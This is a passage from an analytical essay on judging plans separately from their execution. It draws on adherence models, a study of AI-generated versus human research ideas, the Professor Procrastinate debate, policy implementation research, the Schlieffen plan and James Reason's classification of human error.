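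The two results are compatible because one is about finding a problem for a given adherence level, and the other is about the reverse. A planner can't tell whether a 99% reliable executor is reliable enough without knowing what happens in her particular task when the executor lapses.

In one of their simulations, an operator looks after a machine that wears out in stages until it breaks. The ideal plan is to wait while the machine is in fairly good condition and repair it after that. The operator's habit is always to wait. When adherence is 0.88 or higher, the ideal plan is still the best recommendation, so assuming perfect adherence loses nothing. Below that, the assumption reduces the return by up to 13.34% compared with the best recommendation for that operator. If the operator's habit is instead to repair the machine once it has broken, the loss is at most about 0.5% down to an adherence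 of 0.35, and about 4% below that.

The effect of habit is easier to see in a simplified medical problem because the ideal plan stays the same throughout. That plan is to give a low dose to patients in the two healthiest states and a high dose to the rest.

| Habitual dose | Ideal plan stays best at adherence of at least | Largest loss at lower adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.82 | 6.52% |
| Medium | 0.51 | 0.97% |
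| High | 0.20 | Close to 0% |

How an executor departs from the plan can matter as much as how often she does. Someone who habitually chooses the high dose loses very little by departing from the plan. These percentages measure the shortfall from the best possible recommendation, so even a loss of 13.34% does not necessarily mean that the advice did harm, although it did in the five-state example. They also come from small invented problems, not from records of real operators or doctors.

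A planner who doesn't know the executor's adherence may still be able to account for it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if she knows only a range and wants the best guaranteed return, she should plan for the lowest value in it, so a cautious lower bound is enough. Chen and colleagues show how an adviser can learn adherence by watching the person. Their algorithm starts by assuming that the person takes all advice, revises the estimate after each round, and gives seriously suboptimal advice in only a limited number of rounds. It requires the adviser to know the person's habits, but they give a second algorithm for an adviser who doesn't. Their adviser may also stay silent, which makes sense when the person is already doing well or is unlikely to listen.

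All of this supports the argument when a task is repeated, because the planner can observe lapses and adjust. The support is weaker for a plan that someone will carry out once, under conditions nobody has seen before. The planner may then have no sound estimate of habit or adherence, so it is less clear that she has ignored anything foreseeable.

### Research ideas before and after someone carries them out

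People usually have to judge a plan before anyone has tried it. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such judgements hold up for research proposals. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for experiments on language models, some from human researchers and some from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a now-outdated model. The experts did not know which ideas came from the AI, and they gave those ideas higher scores.

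Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from a topic of their choice. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. The researchers had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper on what they found. They could adjust experimental details but not the central method. Fifty-eight expert reviewers, again without knowing where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

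| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas ended up with lower scores on every measure, but these final differences were not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The difference in the drops is therefore the more reliable result. For most measures, an idea's score before execution was also only weakly related to its score afterwards.

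Six of the AI's ideas, and none of the human ones, called for people, often experts or native speakers, to evaluate the results. The executors used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. Before execution, one reviewer praised such a proposal because native speakers would take part. After execution, a reviewer criticised the same project for having no manual evaluation. The proposal had earned credit for a step that its executor was unlikely to carry out. But when Si and colleagues removed all six ideas, the scores of the AI's ideas still dropped significantly more than those of the human ideas, so such steps explain only a small part of the result.

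They attribute more of the gap to what reviewers could see. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and scored the idea on that assumption. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, weak metrics and high computing costs. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which represents the reasoning of research papers as graphs, summarises the study similarly. It rules out the executors' changes as the cause and attributes the gap to the ideas and the judge.

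The study is therefore good evidence for Martin's doubt about calling an untried strategy brilliant, but weaker evidence that plans needing flawless execution are bad. Si and colleagues measured the difference between a forecast and a later verdict, which is not the same as the execution gap. An idea that would have failed no matter who carried it out shows a large drop in the study, even though it has no execution gap.

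The study also can't show whether a particular idea failed because it was poor or because its executor made mistakes, since each idea had only one executor. For the comparison between groups, it helps that reviewers judged the two sets of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, at 6.5 and 6.4 out of 10, and equal in code quality. Random assignment also helps, because it makes it unlikely that the AI's ideas all went to worse researchers. To separate the effects of idea and executor, researchers would have to give the same idea to several executors of different skill and see how much the results varied.

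## The argument that a good plan can be poorly carried out

Suppose ten teams carry out the same research idea. Nine get a good result, and the tenth loses its data because someone forgot to back it up. Most people would say that the tenth team carried out a good idea badly, not that the idea was bad for that team. They say the same about recipes, prescriptions and battle plans.

The argument that a good plan can be poorly carried out has three premises. First, we should judge a plan by what following it achieves. Second, an executor who could have followed the plan is responsible for not doing so. Third, an executor's carelessness or unwillingness must not be enough to make a plan bad. On the opposing argument, the planner has to plan for the executor's predictable errors, whereas on this one the executor is to blame for them.

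### What an executor is able to follow

The first premise amounts to judging plans by their ideal value, which on its own would count too many plans as good. "Buy the winning lottery ticket" has an enormous ideal value but is useless advice, because nobody can follow it except by luck. The premise has to be limited to plans that the executor can follow, and a lot then depends on what "can" means.

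In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) proposed a definition of ability while discussing what justice may require of people: a person can do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. Someone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck on the first attempt, but she is not able to do so in this sense, because she would usually fail if she tried again.

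If an executor gets 95% of steps right when she is trying, she gets through ten steps without an error 60% of the time, fourteen steps 49% of the time and twenty steps 36% of the time. If "tend to succeed" means succeeding more often than not, this definition oddly implies that she can do every step of a twenty-step plan but can't do the whole plan without error. After a failure, a critic can correctly say that she could have got the failed step right, but it doesn't follow that she could have carried out the plan.

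### Whether unwillingness is a defence

The second premise is most convincing when the executor did not really try. Estlund imagines a man called Bill who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road. Bill is too selfish to bring himself to wrap the rubbish and put it out for collection, but he has no phobia or compulsion, and he would manage it easily if he tried and didn't give up. It would be silly for him to plead that his selfishness exempts him from the rule against dumping. His plea would be no stronger if every other human being made it too, since each of their pleas would be as weak as his. Estlund concludes that people's unwillingness to do something does not refute a requirement to do it, even if that unwillingness is part of human nature.

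David Wiens challenged the claim that a person may be able to do something she can't bring herself to do, and Estlund (2015) answered him in *Reply to Wiens*. Nicholas Southwood argues that the objection to letting human nature limit requirements fails as it stands, but that its failure points to another way to resist such limits.

Unlike Bill when he dumps, most people who make execution errors are trying to do the right thing, as when a nurse misreads a label at four in the morning. Estlund leaves room for such cases in two ways. First, he accepts, for the sake of argument, that a requirement can fail because it is unreasonably demanding, which is a judgement about the requirement, not a prediction about who will comply. Second, he separates excuses from justifications. Someone who freezes from fear when she could save lives only by crossing a very high glass bridge may deserve little blame,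 but she still ought to have crossed.

The second premise therefore holds only if the executor was able to follow the plan and the plan did not demand too much of her. Even then, it establishes only that she is answerable. The planner may still have been wrong to rely on her, so the argument needs its third premise to show that the plan was good.

### Professor Procrastinate

In *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), Jackson and Pargetter discussed a case that tests the third premise. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is able to write the review, and the best thing he can do is accept and write it. If he accepted, however, he would keep putting the work off and never write it. That would be worse than declining, because if he declined, the editor could ask someone else. The question is whether he should accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and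 Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978 under the name Holly Goldman.

Suppose accepting and writing is worth 100, declining is worth 60, and accepting without writing is worth nothing. According to *possibilism*, a person ought to do an act if it is part of the best series of acts he can perform over his life. The best series starts with accepting, so Procrastinate ought to accept. According to *actualism*, he should compare what would actually happen after each choice. He would not write if he accepted, so accepting would lead to nothing of value while declining would lead to 60, and he ought to decline.

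The possibilist and the actualist can agree that the invited reviewer is able to write the review and that he won't. They disagree about whether accepting and writing is a relevant option for him when he decides how to answer the invitation. The value the possibilist assigns to accepting resembles a plan's ideal value, and the value the actualist assigns resembles its executor-relative value.

An obvious drawback of possibilism is that someone who acts on the obligation to accept may bring about the worst outcome, however bad it is. Possibilists reply that the person's unconditional obligation is to accept and write. If he isn't going to write, he also has a conditional obligation to decline.

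Actualism seems to let people off too easily. Procrastinate escapes a duty to accept just because he would not do the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a much worse case, in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, but actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today because of what he would otherwise do. This verdict is repellent because a person's own faults shouldn't lower the standard that applies to him, which is also why the third premise is attractive.

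Possibilism has a similar problem. Apathetic Andy could play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, but he will give only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. Possibilism permits him to play tonight because he could still give tomorrow, even though he won't give if he plays.

Jackson and Pargetter held that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but he can avoid doing anything wrong. The reason for declining is that he wouldn't write after accepting, so if he did accept and write, that reason would disappear. Their position requires giving up a rule that many find natural, that anyone who ought to do A and B ought to do A. Estlund also rejects the rule. He points out that it is good to have steak and steak sauce, but whether it is good to have the sauce depends on whether there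 will be any steak.

Actual procrastinators are less predictable than the professor. If he had probability p of writing the review after accepting, accepting would be worth 100p on average and would be better than declining only if p were above 0.6. Participants in the debate usually ignore these probabilities and assume there is a fact about what he would do. *Probabilism* offers a solution for those who think a free agent's future has to be open.

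### When someone else writes the plan

Procrastinate himself decides both whether to accept and whether to write the review. Now suppose he asks a friend who knows his habits whether he should accept. If nothing she could say would make him write the review, then whether he writes it is up to him and not her, so she can regard his future idleness as a fact about somebody else.

An actualist will tell the friend to recommend declining, and even some possibilists agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Erik Carlson and Fred Feldman both point out that an adviser also ought to do the best she can, and the best this adviser can do is get him to decline. Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. Hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, and he ought to do so, but if anyone tells him to turn right, he will turn left and all those people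 will die.

So even under possibilism, which ignores an executor's faults in determining his duties, the planner should allow for those faults. The view gives little support to a friend who advises him to accept and later protests that her advice was good. The third premise is plausible as a claim about what the executor ought to do, but false as a claim about which plan to give him, because his carelessness or unwillingness can make a plan the wrong choice.

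Feldman accepts that the best advice may then be untrue, since on his view Procrastinate ought to accept. A conditional plan might avoid this: "Accept if you will write it this month, and otherwise decline." Both sides can endorse that sentence. But it helps only if the professor knows whether he will write the review, and if he sincerely but wrongly expects to, he will accept. The friend may also have more options than the example allows. If a weekly phone call would get the review written, helping the professor carry out the plan may be better than changing it.

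Estlund makes a similar division in politics. He discusses an arrangement that the political theorist Joseph Carens invented, in which taxes give everyone the same income but citizens still work to earn as much as they can before tax. If people would not work that hard, society ought not to set up the arrangement, and Estlund says that any institutional proposal that ignores how people will behave is "worthless". But it may still be true that society ought to set it up *and* comply with it. He calls this kind of claim an institutional principle, to distinguish it from a proposal.

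A plan given to someone else to carry out is a proposal. Estlund's argument can therefore be used to defend the standard that the executor failed to meet, but not a planner who could foresee that failure.

### Theory failure and implementation failure

People who evaluate social programmes separate a plan from its execution because, when a programme fails, they need to know whether to abandon the idea. In *Evaluative Research* (1967), the sociologist Edward Suchman (not Lucy Suchman, who studied the photocopier users) distinguished a programme that never put its theory into practice from one whose theory was wrong. Carol Weiss developed the distinction in *Evaluation Research* (1972). A programme is meant to start a causal process that produces the desired effect. An *implementation failure* occurs when the process never starts, and a *theory failure* occurs when it starts but doesn't produce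 the effect.

If a scheme sends volunteers into schools to read with weak readers three times a week, and the children read no better at the end of the year, test scores alone can't show an evaluator why. If she also counts the sessions and finds that volunteers came to only a third of them, she has learned little about whether reading with children works. If the volunteers came to every session and the children read a great deal but did not improve, she has evidence against the idea.

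The distinction helps us decide what to believe about an idea, but it doesn't show who was at fault. Suppose volunteers drop out in 40 of 50 schools because three visits a week is more than people with jobs can manage. Each of the 40 is an implementation failure, but together they are good evidence that the scheme will fail in the next school too. The planner could fix that by asking for one visit a week. The ten successful schools are also a doubtful guide to how well the scheme works when fully carried out, because they may have better teachers or more retired parents nearby, and their children might have improved anyway.

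Linder and Peters (1987), in *A Design Perspective on Policy Implementation*, classify government failures a little differently. They agree that officials may undermine a reasonable policy, on purpose or by accident, but they add two kinds of failure that even perfect execution cannot prevent. A policy may be unworkable because its designers were too ambitious or misunderstood the problem. It may also achieve its stated aim but do more harm than good through side effects, as when a welfare programme makes all its payments but its eligibility rules damage families.

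They also suggest that implementation failure may be the least common of these, though they give no counts. And they think it is much easier to correct a design before a programme starts than to change how organisations behave afterwards. Both points make it harder for a planner to blame the executor.

### Choosing plans for being easy to carry out

Studies of implementation had shown that the lowest-level officials, who deal with the public, have great influence over what a policy becomes. Some scholars then recommended "backward mapping", which starts from what those officials do and works back to what the policy should be. Linder and Peters wrote their paper against this approach, objecting that it turns a difficulty into a standard and makes ease of implementation the test of good policy.

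Their objection is partly about democracy. They quote an example from Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn, who ask whether anyone should calmly accept continued, openly racist behaviour by officers on the street if a Home Secretary is committed to better relations between the police and black youths. Voters elect governments to make policy, and Linder and Peters suggest that implementers who dislike the policy should stand for election. This is a political version of the third premise, and the premise is strongest here. The officers' unwillingness is a reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't make the aim worse.

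Linder and Peters' main example of a policy chosen for its ease is Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The government already knew how to run social insurance, so officials expected another insurance programme to be easier to administer than the alternatives. They were right, and Linder and Peters say implementation has not been the problem. But insurance of this kind makes patients pay part of the cost, and older people have little scope to earn more as those payments rise. In their view, the programme did not adequately meet the needs of the people it was for.

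The example shows that a plan can be easy to carry out and still be wrong. Executor-relative value depends on what a plan achieves as well as on how easy it is to carry out, so the example doesn't count against choosing plans by that value. Linder and Peters also don't show that a programme harder to administer would have served older people better in practice, which a planner in the 1960s would have needed to know.

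An obvious objection to Linder and Peters is that aims matter little if nobody can carry out a programme that achieves them. They answer that setting clear aims at the outset helps people avoid measures that work against those aims. They add that pursuing an aim that is out of reach in the short term may begin progress towards it, while settling for what is feasible can waste resources and make a better programme harder to introduce later.

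This second answer holds only when carrying out part of a plan is better than carrying out none of it. A city that aims for 100 miles of cycle lanes and builds 60 is still better off than if it had built none. But Procrastinate, who does only the first half of the best thing he can do, ends up with the worst result. The doctor who started a new treatment and reverted to her old habits also did worse than if she had never begun. If the person carrying out a plan may fall short, the planner has to find out whether a partial result would be better than none before aiming for the ideal.

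### Standards that nobody meets

A more general form of the reply is that a standard nobody can meet cannot guide anyone. Goldman gave a version of it in the debate over Procrastinate. Some people will fail to do a later act whatever they now intend. She thought it pointless for a moral principle to assess options that include that act, because these people "could not make practical use of" the instruction.

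Estlund answers that the duty to accept and write does guide the professor, since it requires him to do both. It doesn't specify what he should do if he won't write, but nobody takes that as proof that he has no such duty. Jackson and Pargetter set a sensible limit when they write that, although perhaps nobody has ever done everything he or she ought to, no ethical theory should make doing so impossible.

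It therefore matters whether people can't meet a standard or merely don't. Procrastinate is able to fulfil the duty. But an executor who is right 95% of the time can't meet a requirement to complete twenty steps without error, at least on the definition of ability above. Such a standard may still be useful for measurement, as perfect-use rates are for comparing contraceptives, but it would be strange to blame a user for falling short of a rate that describes ideal conditions.

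### The Schlieffen plan

The best-known dispute of this kind is about the German invasion of France in 1914. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German General Staff until the end of 1905, left his successor, Helmuth von Moltke the younger, a memorandum on a war with France in which a very strong right wing would march through Belgium and the southern tip of the Netherlands, pass west of Paris and trap the French army from behind. Moltke gave a larger share of the troops to the left wing in Alsace-Lorraine. He also kept out of the Netherlands, so two armies had to squeeze past the fortress of Liège. During the advance he sent two corps from the right wing to East Prussia, where they arrived too late for the battle of Tannenberg. In September the French and British stopped the Germans at the Marne.

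After the war, former staff officers such as Hermann von Kuhl and Wilhelm Groener argued that Schlieffen's plan would have won if Moltke had not weakened it. Moltke had died in 1916 and could not answer. Kuhl had been chief of staff of the First Army at the Marne, and Groener had run the army's railways, so both had reason to prefer an explanation that blamed someone else.

The historian Gerhard Ritter, who published the memorandum in 1956, thought the plan had been a gamble from the start. Schlieffen himself had admitted in the memorandum that the army was too weak for what he wanted to do around Paris. In *Supplying War* (1977), Martin van Creveld reached a similar verdict from the supply records. By the time of the Marne, most of the German armies had moved too far ahead of the railheads that supplied them. Van Creveld even thought Moltke's changes had improved the supply arrangements.

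The generals believed that the plan had a high ideal value and that Moltke wasted it. Ritter and van Creveld doubted that it would have worked even if he had followed it exactly. Evidence can bear on that question, though nobody can rerun the campaign to test it.

The generals' case would be stronger if the roads and railways behind the right wing had spare capacity in early September, and if a few more corps there would probably have changed the outcome. If the army could not have moved or fed those corps, Moltke's transfers did little harm. The case also depends on how many of the units in the memorandum existed, and how fast the French could bring troops to Paris by rail while the Germans came on foot.

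The evidence on supply favours the critics. Van Creveld thought that enough had reached the front to feed the armies, and he did not claim that hunger lost the battle, but he argued that most of the armies could not have gone much further after a victory. This makes it doubtful that Schlieffen's plan could have destroyed the French army, though it leaves open whether better decisions in September could have avoided the retreat.

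Moltke's role is also hard to classify. He carried out Schlieffen's ideas, but he was the planner for the generals who led the armies in 1914, and he had deliberately changed the deployment over several years. Since 1999 the historian Terence Zuber has argued that the memorandum was never a war plan at all. Other historians reject this. If Zuber is right, Moltke had no plan of Schlieffen's to depart from, and the generals were comparing the plan that failed with one that nobody had adopted.

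### Whether the dispute is only verbal

People who agree on the facts may seem to have nothing left to argue about. Plan A is worth 100 if followed perfectly and 60 to an executor who gets 95% of steps right. Someone who knows both figures can call the plan good or bad, and the choice of word seems to make no difference. The blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute (2009)* quotes Jackson and Pargetter saying something similar about Procrastinate. They write that the options to compare depend on exactly which question one wants answered.

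This is right about many disputes, and reporting both values is often the best way to settle them. But some decisions need a single answer, such as when a manager has to give this executor either Plan A or Plan B. Plan B is worth 69 to the executor, so it is the better choice if the executor can't improve in time, even if people call Plan A the better plan.

Neither figure is enough to assign blame. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose, and the hospital knows both the ideal value of its procedure and its average result on that ward. Those figures would be the same whether she had ignored an alarm out of boredom or had been awake for twenty hours. To decide whether to discipline her, the hospital has to ask what she was able to do, whether the procedure demanded too much of her, and what the people who wrote it knew about the ward. People who agree on both figures can still have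 a substantive disagreement about these questions.

Training an AI planner also forces a choice, because common training methods give each plan a single number, the reward, and adjust the planner to write plans that get higher rewards. A developer could combine both values into one reward, but would then have to choose the weights. For the 95% executor, Plan A gets the higher reward if the ideal value counts for more than about 24% of the total. An even split gives A about 80 and B about 70, so it would train the planner to prefer A, even though A is worth less to the executor who has to carry it out.

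## Which departures from a plan count as errors

How valuable Plans A and B were to an executor depended on how often she got a step wrong. A planner would normally measure that rate by counting the differences between the executor's actions and the written plan. But an executor may depart from a plan because her attention wandered, because she noticed a danger the planner had missed, or because she objected to the step. A planner who counts all of these as errors will think the executor less reliable than she is, and may then design the next plan to leave her less room to use good judgment.

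### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Safety researchers often start from the classification in psychologist James Reason's *Human Error* (1990). He defined an error as an occasion when a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. The University of New Mexico's online course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* quotes his definitions of the main types. *Slips* and *lapses* are failures to carry out or remember a sequence of actions, whether or not the plan was adequate. *Mistakes* are failures of judgement in choosing an objective or the means to it, whether or not the actions then go as planned.

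Reason gave medical examples in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of a later book. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip. A nurse who gives a dose late has a lapse. A junior doctor who doesn't know that patients with kidney disease need a smaller dose makes a mistake.

Reason distinguished errors from *violations*, which he described as deliberate but "not necessarily reprehensible" departures from practices that designers, managers or regulators consider necessary for safety. In *Understanding adverse events* (1995), he called errors problems of handling information and violations problems of motivation, and argued that different types need different kinds of risk management. For example, a clearer label may stop a nurse from picking up the wrong bottle, but it won't persuade a nurse to follow a rule that seems pointless.

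These definitions work best for one person who forms an intention and then acts on it. When a planner hands a plan to an executor, each has their own intentions. Massaiu (2006), in *Human error and models of behaviour*, points out that Reason's definition of error doesn't specify whose intended outcome counts. He recommends the psychologist Jacques Leplat's distinction. An "error for the expert" is a difference between what the person who set the task expected and what the worker did. An "error for the subject" is a difference between what the worker wanted to do and what she thinks she did. When the photocopier user loaded one page, she made an error for the expert but, at that moment, no error for the subject.

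An execution error is a departure from the plan that the executor would disown if she saw it. She need not have noticed it, but the planner's disapproval alone does not make a departure an error. A refusal is a departure that she chooses while knowing what the plan requires. Refusals that serve the planner's aim better than obedience would are *corrections*.

Estimates of how much human error contributes to incidents can vary greatly depending on how error is defined. Massaiu cites a review of surveys from 1960 to 1990 in which these estimates ranged from about 20% to about 80%. The surveys covered different industries and stages of work, but he thinks estimates would still vary widely within one industry because researchers don't agree on what human error means.

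### One evacuation plan and ten departures

Suppose an office has an evacuation plan for its fourth-floor warden. When the alarm sounds, she checks every room, locks the records room, sends everyone down the east stairs, brings a colleague who uses a wheelchair down in an evacuation chair, and counts heads in the car park.

A planner can try to *prevent* a departure by making it less likely, or *absorb* it by keeping the result good when it happens. The planner can also *leave* it alone, so that the executor's choice has its full effect.

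| What the warden does | Kind of departure | What a better plan would do |
|---|---|---|
| Means to use the east stairs but leads people to the west stairs, which she takes every day | Slip | Absorb it by posting a helper at the foot of each staircase |
| Forgets to check the quiet room | Lapse | Prevent it with a list of rooms on a card, and absorb it by checking the head count against the sign-in sheet |
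| Decides that somebody has burnt some toast, and waits | Mistake | Prevent it by telling her to start at once, whatever she thinks the cause is |
| Takes the lift because it is quicker | Violation | Prevent it by explaining how a lift can trap people in a fire |
| Holds the floor map upside down and picks the west stairs | Misreading | Prevent it with a sign on each stair door |
| Can't unfold the evacuation chair | Lack of skill | Prevent it by training her or giving the job to someone else |
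| Finds that the evacuation chair is missing | Lack of means | Prevent it with a weekly check, and absorb it with a second chair |
| Finds smoke in the east stairs and uses the west stairs | Correction | Leave it, and authorise it in advance |
| Refuses to spend a minute on the records room | Disagreement with the aim | Explain the step, then leave the choice to her |
| Calls off a drill because a colleague has chest pains | Stopping the plan | Leave it, and make stopping safe |

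Lapses matter especially because Reason expected omissions to be the most common type of error. A person can leave a step out when forming the intention, forget it before the time comes, or skip it while acting, and then fail to notice the omission when checking progress. Whichever of these happens, a head count can reveal that someone is missing, but a card listing the rooms helps only if the warden looks at it.

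A missing chair does not clearly belong to either category. The warden would have used it if she could, so she hasn't refused. If she and a colleague carry the man down by hand, she has no reason to disown that either. Calling this an execution error would attribute the failure to the wrong person, since the person responsible for the equipment, not the warden, could have prevented it.

Preventing an error can also prevent a correction. If the planner had the west stairs locked, the warden couldn't take them from habit or because she misread the map, but she also couldn't use them when smoke filled the east stairs. Putting helpers at the foot of both staircases lets the plan tolerate either error and still allows her to avoid the smoke. A planner who doesn't know why executors depart from a step therefore has some reason to prefer tolerating the departure to blocking it.

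This reason does not apply to refusals. The planner may want the records room shut because a closed door slows a fire. If the warden locks the room once she knows this, she had only lacked information. If she still thinks nobody should risk a minute to protect paper, a self-locking door would override her decision rather than protect her against a slip.

Stopping halfway can do harm, as it did when the doctor began a new treatment and then returned to her old habits. If the warden calls off the drill while people are on the stairs, some may turn back and meet others coming down. The planner can agree on a signal that means "stop the drill, and carry on down to the ground floor", which makes stopping safer but no harder for the warden to call.

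### Departures that improve the result

The merchants mentioned earlier, who overrode a tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, worked for a retailer of replacement car parts. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes them as the corporate buyers responsible for stocking. The tool recommended removing products from particular stores, and a merchant could override it by keeping a product on sale. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

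Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that these overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. The overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining products but raised it for products in the growth stage of their life cycle.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet interpret this as a sign that merchants have information the tool lacks when there is little sales history. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because it varied who made the decision and not what the merchants knew. A merchant who was just reluctant to drop anything would also gain on growing products and lose on declining ones. Either way, the average of −5.77% is a poor predictor of any particular override's effect. The retailer would presumably have done better by trusting the merchants on growing products and the tool on the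 others.

At Alibaba's warehouses, packers departed from the prescribed packing for 5.8% of packages. Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that these departures increased packing time, but that packers made some of them because they had more information and better solutions than the algorithm. The algorithm did not account for goods that fold or compress, so a packer could sometimes fit an order into a smaller box.

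Departures are common in dangerous work too. Massaiu quotes a survey in which 86% of fighter pilots said they often or fairly often used automated systems in non-standard ways. In *Violations and migrations in health care* (2006), Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues write that violations can increase performance and job satisfaction, that most have limited safety consequences, and that organisations often tolerate them. Well-intended violations can still be unsafe, though. *Fallibility, performance, patient safety and teamwork*, a review of human factors in surgery, describes almost all violations as well intended, but its examples of harmful ones include a surgeon who knowingly keeps operating with a hole in a glove.

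Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's five-state example also has a version in which departures help. The only change is that State 5, which used to be worthless, now pays 2 in every period, twice as much as State 4. The returns become:

| Choice at State 1 | Next choice | Probability at 50% adherence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Recommendation | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Recommendation | Habit | 0.25 | 1.05 |
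| Habit | Recommendation | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Habit | Habit | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Her average return is (0.55 + 1.05 + 1.00 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.775, compared with 0.55 if she always follows the recommendation and 0.50 if she never does. For any adherence θ, the return is 0.5 + 1.05θ − θ², which exceeds 0.55 when θ is between 5% and 100%. A manager who persuaded this doctor to follow every recommendation would reduce her return by 0.225.

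This can happen only because both the recommendation and the habit are flawed. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that if either were the best possible policy for the true situation, no mixture of the two could do better than it. The best course here, which returns 1.05, is to give the new treatment as the software recommends and then follow up in the doctor's usual way. At 50% adherence, she does this only a quarter of the time. When departures improve results on average, the planner should look for the fault in the plan, because correcting it may improve results more than leaving the executor to depart at random.

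### What a log leaves out

A camera on the fourth-floor landing would record the same thing, the warden leading people to the west stairs, in three of the ten cases above: the slip, the misreading and the correction. Massaiu gives a simpler example: a driver who passes a red light may not have noticed it or may have been in a hurry. Software logs, too, usually show that the executor took a different action from the one the planner recommended, but not why.

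Such a record may reveal little, as the two versions of the five-state example show. At 50% adherence, the doctor takes each of the four routes a quarter of the time in both versions, so logs of her choices would look the same, even though her average return is 0.275 in the harmful version and 0.775 in the helpful one.

Recording results as well would distinguish these two doctors over many patients, but it can't settle whether a single departure was an error. If the warden who took the west stairs out of habit happened to avoid a fire she didn't know about, her slip had a good result but was still a slip. Results also don't show what would have happened without the departure.

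If a developer treats every departure in a log as an error and fits a model of the executor to that log, the model will include corrections and refusals as errors. This method resembles the "person approach" that Reason described in *Human error* (2000). That approach traces both errors and procedural violations to mental failings such as forgetfulness.

Counting corrections as errors can reverse the choice between Plans A and B. If the log shows departures at 5% of steps and all of them are errors, A is worth about 60 and B about 69. Suppose instead that two-fifths of the departures are corrections that leave the result at least as good. The error rate is then 3%, so A is worth at least 100 × 0.97¹⁰, or about 74, while B is worth about 70. A developer who counted every departure as an error would still choose B, giving up about 4 points of value to avoid errors that the executor doesn't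 make.

There is still a serious argument for ignoring the causes of departures. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe their model as agnostic about why people depart from recommendations. They prove that the best recommendation is the same whether the executor departs at random or at the worst possible moments, provided she follows the advice to at least the same minimum degree. A planner who knows the executor's habit and adherence, and whose model of the task is right, can therefore choose the best plan without knowing her reasons.

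Both of those conditions are harder to meet when training a planner. The planner will write new plans, and the cause of a departure affects whether it will happen again under them. Clearer signs would reduce misreadings but would not affect the warden who disagrees about the records room. Corrections are also evidence that the planner's model of the task is wrong. If the developer treats them as random error, the planner may learn to add spare time and extra checks instead of learning that the east stairs fill with smoke.

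### Data that would separate errors from refusals

The most direct evidence of whether a departure was an error comes from the test in the definition of an execution error. Someone shows the executor how her action differed from the plan and asks whether she meant it to. It is best to ask before she knows the result, since people may claim they intended a slip that turned out well, or call a decision a slip if it turned out badly. Women in the contraceptive surveys probably over-reported use, so it is risky to rely on such accounts alone.

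Researchers studying community pharmacies used explanations of this kind in *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*. They each sorted the violations that participants reported by how the participants justified them, then discussed their classifications until they agreed. Their categories, taken from Reason, included routine violations, which have become normal practice, and situational violations, in which the rule does not suit the circumstances. Classifying departures this way takes far more work than collecting logs, but a developer could do it for a sample.

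Records of what the executor could see and hear at the time, and of what she did next, would also help. If a smoke detector in the east stairs went off before the warden turned west, it becomes much more likely that she was correcting the plan. If she turned back after a few steps, she had probably noticed a slip.

The direction of a departure can also be informative. An Alibaba packer who fits an order into a smaller box than the prescribed one has found a better solution, at least in its use of space. A packer who switches to a larger box may be saving effort. The revised recommendations that Sun and colleagues tested at Alibaba reduced both departures and packing time. The shorter packing time matters because a fall in departures is not an improvement in itself, and in the helpful five-state example it would make the outcome worse.

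Repeated departures at the same step aren't reliable evidence of deliberate choice, because slips can recur there too. Reason argued that errors take recurrent and predictable forms, and that some situations keep producing the same error in different people. British studies of trains that passed signals at danger found that a small number of signals accounted for a large share of the cases, which suggested that those signals were hard to see or badly placed. If many executors depart at one step, the planner should look closely at that step, but can't conclude that they all disagree with it.

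Experiments can provide better evidence, because a change may affect one cause of departures without affecting others. If departures fall when the planner enlarges the print, some were misreadings, and if they fall when the planner explains the purpose of the step, some came from missing information or disagreement. According to IESE, a business school, most managers at the fashion retailer Zara were more likely to depart from recommended prices when they had too many to check. When Zara changed the managers' dashboards to give clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned, adherence increased most among those who had overridden the tool most. That suggests at least some of their overrides had come from poor information about results rather than a settled objection to the tool.

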